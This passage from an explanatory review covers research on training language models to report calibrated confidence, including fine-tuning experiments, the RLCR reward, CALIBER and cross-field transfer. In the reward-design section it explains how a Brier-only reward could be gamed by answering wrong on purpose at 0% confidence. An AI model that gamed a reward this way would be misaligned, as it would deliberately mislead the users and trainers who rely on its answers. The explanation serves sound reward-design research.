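Training GPT-4.1-mini on either single questions or comparisons between questions mostly didn't improve its performance on the other task. A model that had learned to estimate its chance of being right should do better on both. After training only on single questions, its success at comparing questions rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on the medical questions, but didn't change significantly on TruthfulQA (0.47 to 0.44) or LegalBench (0.70 to 0.74). Training only on comparisons left AUROC for stated confidence the same or slightly lower on all three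 sets.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines. Their results suggest that some of the gain from confidence training comes from learning to express information the model already has as a number in one particular format. Training on both tasks raised the AUROC of stated confidence over the three new sets combined from 0.73 to 0.76 in GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 in Llama.

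The gains on MetaMedQA and LegalBench better indicate what a user could expect in a new subject than gains on familiar benchmarks, such as Qwen3-4B's gains after SFT in the previous section.

### Examples of low confidence

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli registered his methods and criteria for success before testing Gemma 3 4B. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set a confidence target for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

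This rule removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could fit the training data well by always writing 95%. After training, its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, this result meant the project should stop.

Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. This unplanned, exploratory version reached the AUROC of 0.774 mentioned earlier. A control model trained with the same targets randomly reassigned among the questions reached only 0.501, so the gain came from matching confidence to the right questions, not from practice with the format. The exploratory version also did better than a score based on the spread of the next-token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.701.

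Accuracy fell to 49.7% in this version too. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to be the main cause, because the first version lost just as much accuracy without them. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. Training on trivia with confidence labels shouldn't teach a model that much about academic subjects, but the trained model also answered in a different format, which may have made its existing knowledge easier to use. Because the set of wrong answers changed so much, the rise in AUROC is weak evidence of better judgement.

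The paper says the result recovers about three-quarters of the information in ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten samples were right, which requires knowing the answers, whereas ordinary sampling agreement does not. The experiment used one small model and one training run of each kind, so its clearest lesson is that a model can't learn when to report low confidence from training examples in which low confidence almost never appears.

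### Rewards for honest confidence

Fine-tuning copies a target that a researcher has computed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model can instead write an answer and a confidence and receive a reward that depends on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

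reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence gets −0.81.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero if the stated confidence equals the true probability and reduces the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the two match. It is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

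The correctness term is needed because a model rewarded only for its Brier score could get the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer gets 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average. Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule can bring this problem back. With the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the same honest answer would get 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

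Better ranking and better scale both increase the reward. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.20 if it always states 100% confidence and 0.36 if it always states 60%. If it can separate the half of its answers with a 90% chance of being right from the half with a 30% chance, and states those probabilities, the average is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The larger gain here comes from correcting the scale, which requires only one number. The further gain requires information about individual answers, which no reward can supply if the model doesn't have it.

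Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared RLCR with RLVR, which rewards only correctness, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six question sets that weren't used in training.

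| Confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, second model's prediction | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

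RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, with accuracy less than one percentage point below RLVR's. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, much better than the stated confidence of either of the other two models, but the RLVR model's answer-token probability already had an AUROC of 0.72. On familiar questions, the new reward seems mainly to have taught the model to use information it already had when stating its confidence, and to state that confidence on the right scale. Some of its ability to rank answers may also come from noticing that paragraphs were missing, which indicates how hard a question is but doesn't involve checking the answer.

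The result on the other sets is more impressive, because no other score came close to 0.68. ECE on those sets was still 0.21, so a user would have to recalibrate the scores before relying on their values.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 in other subjects. Adding a short fine-tuning stage before RLCR, with 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty, raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.66 but lowered accuracy in other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The second model's predictions also had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, but only 0.55 in other subjects.

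The improvement from RLCR came more from its reward than from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models write before giving a number. In an additional test on HotpotQA, asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports gains from a fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT. One of the paper's confidence scores averages the values of the ten digits that could follow "0." in the stated confidence, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit. This gives a finer scale than the single number the model writes. CalibSFT raised this score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar benchmarks. On unfamiliar ones, it lowered the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228, though better calibration alone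 could explain a drop that large.

### Training two confidence scores

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The training program samples several responses to each problem. It rewards the first confidence for matching the share of those responses that were right, and the second for matching whether the response it came with was right. It gives separate rewards for correctness and for following the required format.

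The first confidence was difficult to train because GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses to the same problem, and those responses all have the same target for the first confidence. If the model writes similar numbers each time, the rewards barely differ and it learns almost nothing. The researchers therefore trained the first confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

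All the training problems were mathematical. The table gives results for the second confidence, before and after training.

| Test questions | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
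| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

On GPQA, training improved the smaller model's calibration but didn't make it better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. ECE fell by more than three-quarters, while AUROC didn't change. The Brier score after training was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 the model would have got by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy on GPQA.

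Gains in ranking can also carry over to another subject. After training on mathematics, the larger model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.597 to 0.857. The training can't have taught it much trivia, so the model must already have had information about which trivia answers were right, and the training made its stated confidence reflect that information.

A model doesn't seem to need two confidence scores to rank its answers well. The researchers also trained a version that gave only a score after answering, rewarded for matching the share of correct responses. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an AUROC of 0.733 on GPQA and 0.868 on TriviaQA, slightly higher than with two scores, but its ECE was also higher on both sets. Another version gave only a score before reasoning. Its scores were nearly constant, and on mathematics it had an AUROC of 0.508 despite an ECE of 0.023, almost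 the best of all the versions.

The second confidence depends on the answer. On the three unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's confidence rose on average by 5.0 percentage points after a right answer and fell by 3.6 points after a wrong one. The results on mathematics may be slightly too good, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

### How far the gains carry over

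In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between predicted and actual probability was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training.

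They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

If a model assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right. But the probability it assigns to the correct option is 97% if the favored option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A prediction of this probability that follows consistency will therefore be badly wrong when the model strongly prefers a wrong option.

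After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions, its predictions on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with the probability of the correct option. In arithmetic, where the test problems were very similar to the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. But on medical and academic questions, the predictions of the models trained on arithmetic followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Individual questions showed the same pattern, with predictions closer to consistency the further a question was from the training data.

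A likely explanation is that a model can estimate its own consistency in any subject, but needs graded examples about drug interactions, for example, to know that it is often confidently wrong about them. The 2022 predictor had a similar limit. When trained on trivia alone, it was much worse at ranking school math problems than new trivia questions. Estimating consistency would also explain how training on mathematics could help with trivia in *CALIBER*, although that study didn't measure consistency.

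If this is right, training will carry over to new subjects mainly by helping models report uncertainty that repeated sampling would also reveal. It will help much less with self-consistent errors, which the model repeats in every sample. The evidence is limited because Yax and colleagues report correlations instead of AUROC, and their models were fairly small and answered without reasoning. A model that checks a finished solution may also find errors that a model predicting its success in advance cannot.

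Ranking carried over much less well in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a biological hypothesis with up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The models rated their confidence in a hypothesis rather than in their own answer, but the measures are the same. The hypotheses came from three fields: drug effects on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

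The researchers took a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that outputs a single number and trained it on all three fields, which raised its average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.820. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.737 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.752 without this training. The researchers then trained on two fields at a time and tested on the third. The table shows how much of the improvement from training on all three fields remained in the field left out. Calibration and resolution are the two terms of the Brier score described earlier.

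| Field left out | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 86% | 10% |
| Cancer cell genes | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 58% | −7% |

The first two resolution figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the last means the model separated true from false hypotheses slightly worse than it did before any training. In two of the three fields, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

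The lasting gain in calibration may be less general than it looks. In all three fields, exactly half the hypotheses were true, and the untrained model's probabilities were much too low on average. A model could keep much of the gain just by learning to give probabilities that average about 50%, which would be too high in a field where only a tenth of the hypotheses were true.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) found this problem when a confidence method trained on one clinical dataset was applied to another. The method still ranked versions of a case correctly by how much useful evidence they contained, but its confidence stayed close to the success rate in the original dataset. A small graded sample from the new dataset could correct the overall level of confidence, as the 50 answers did for GPT-oss-120B. Recalibration couldn't restore the biology model's missing ranking, which depended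 on training in the field itself.
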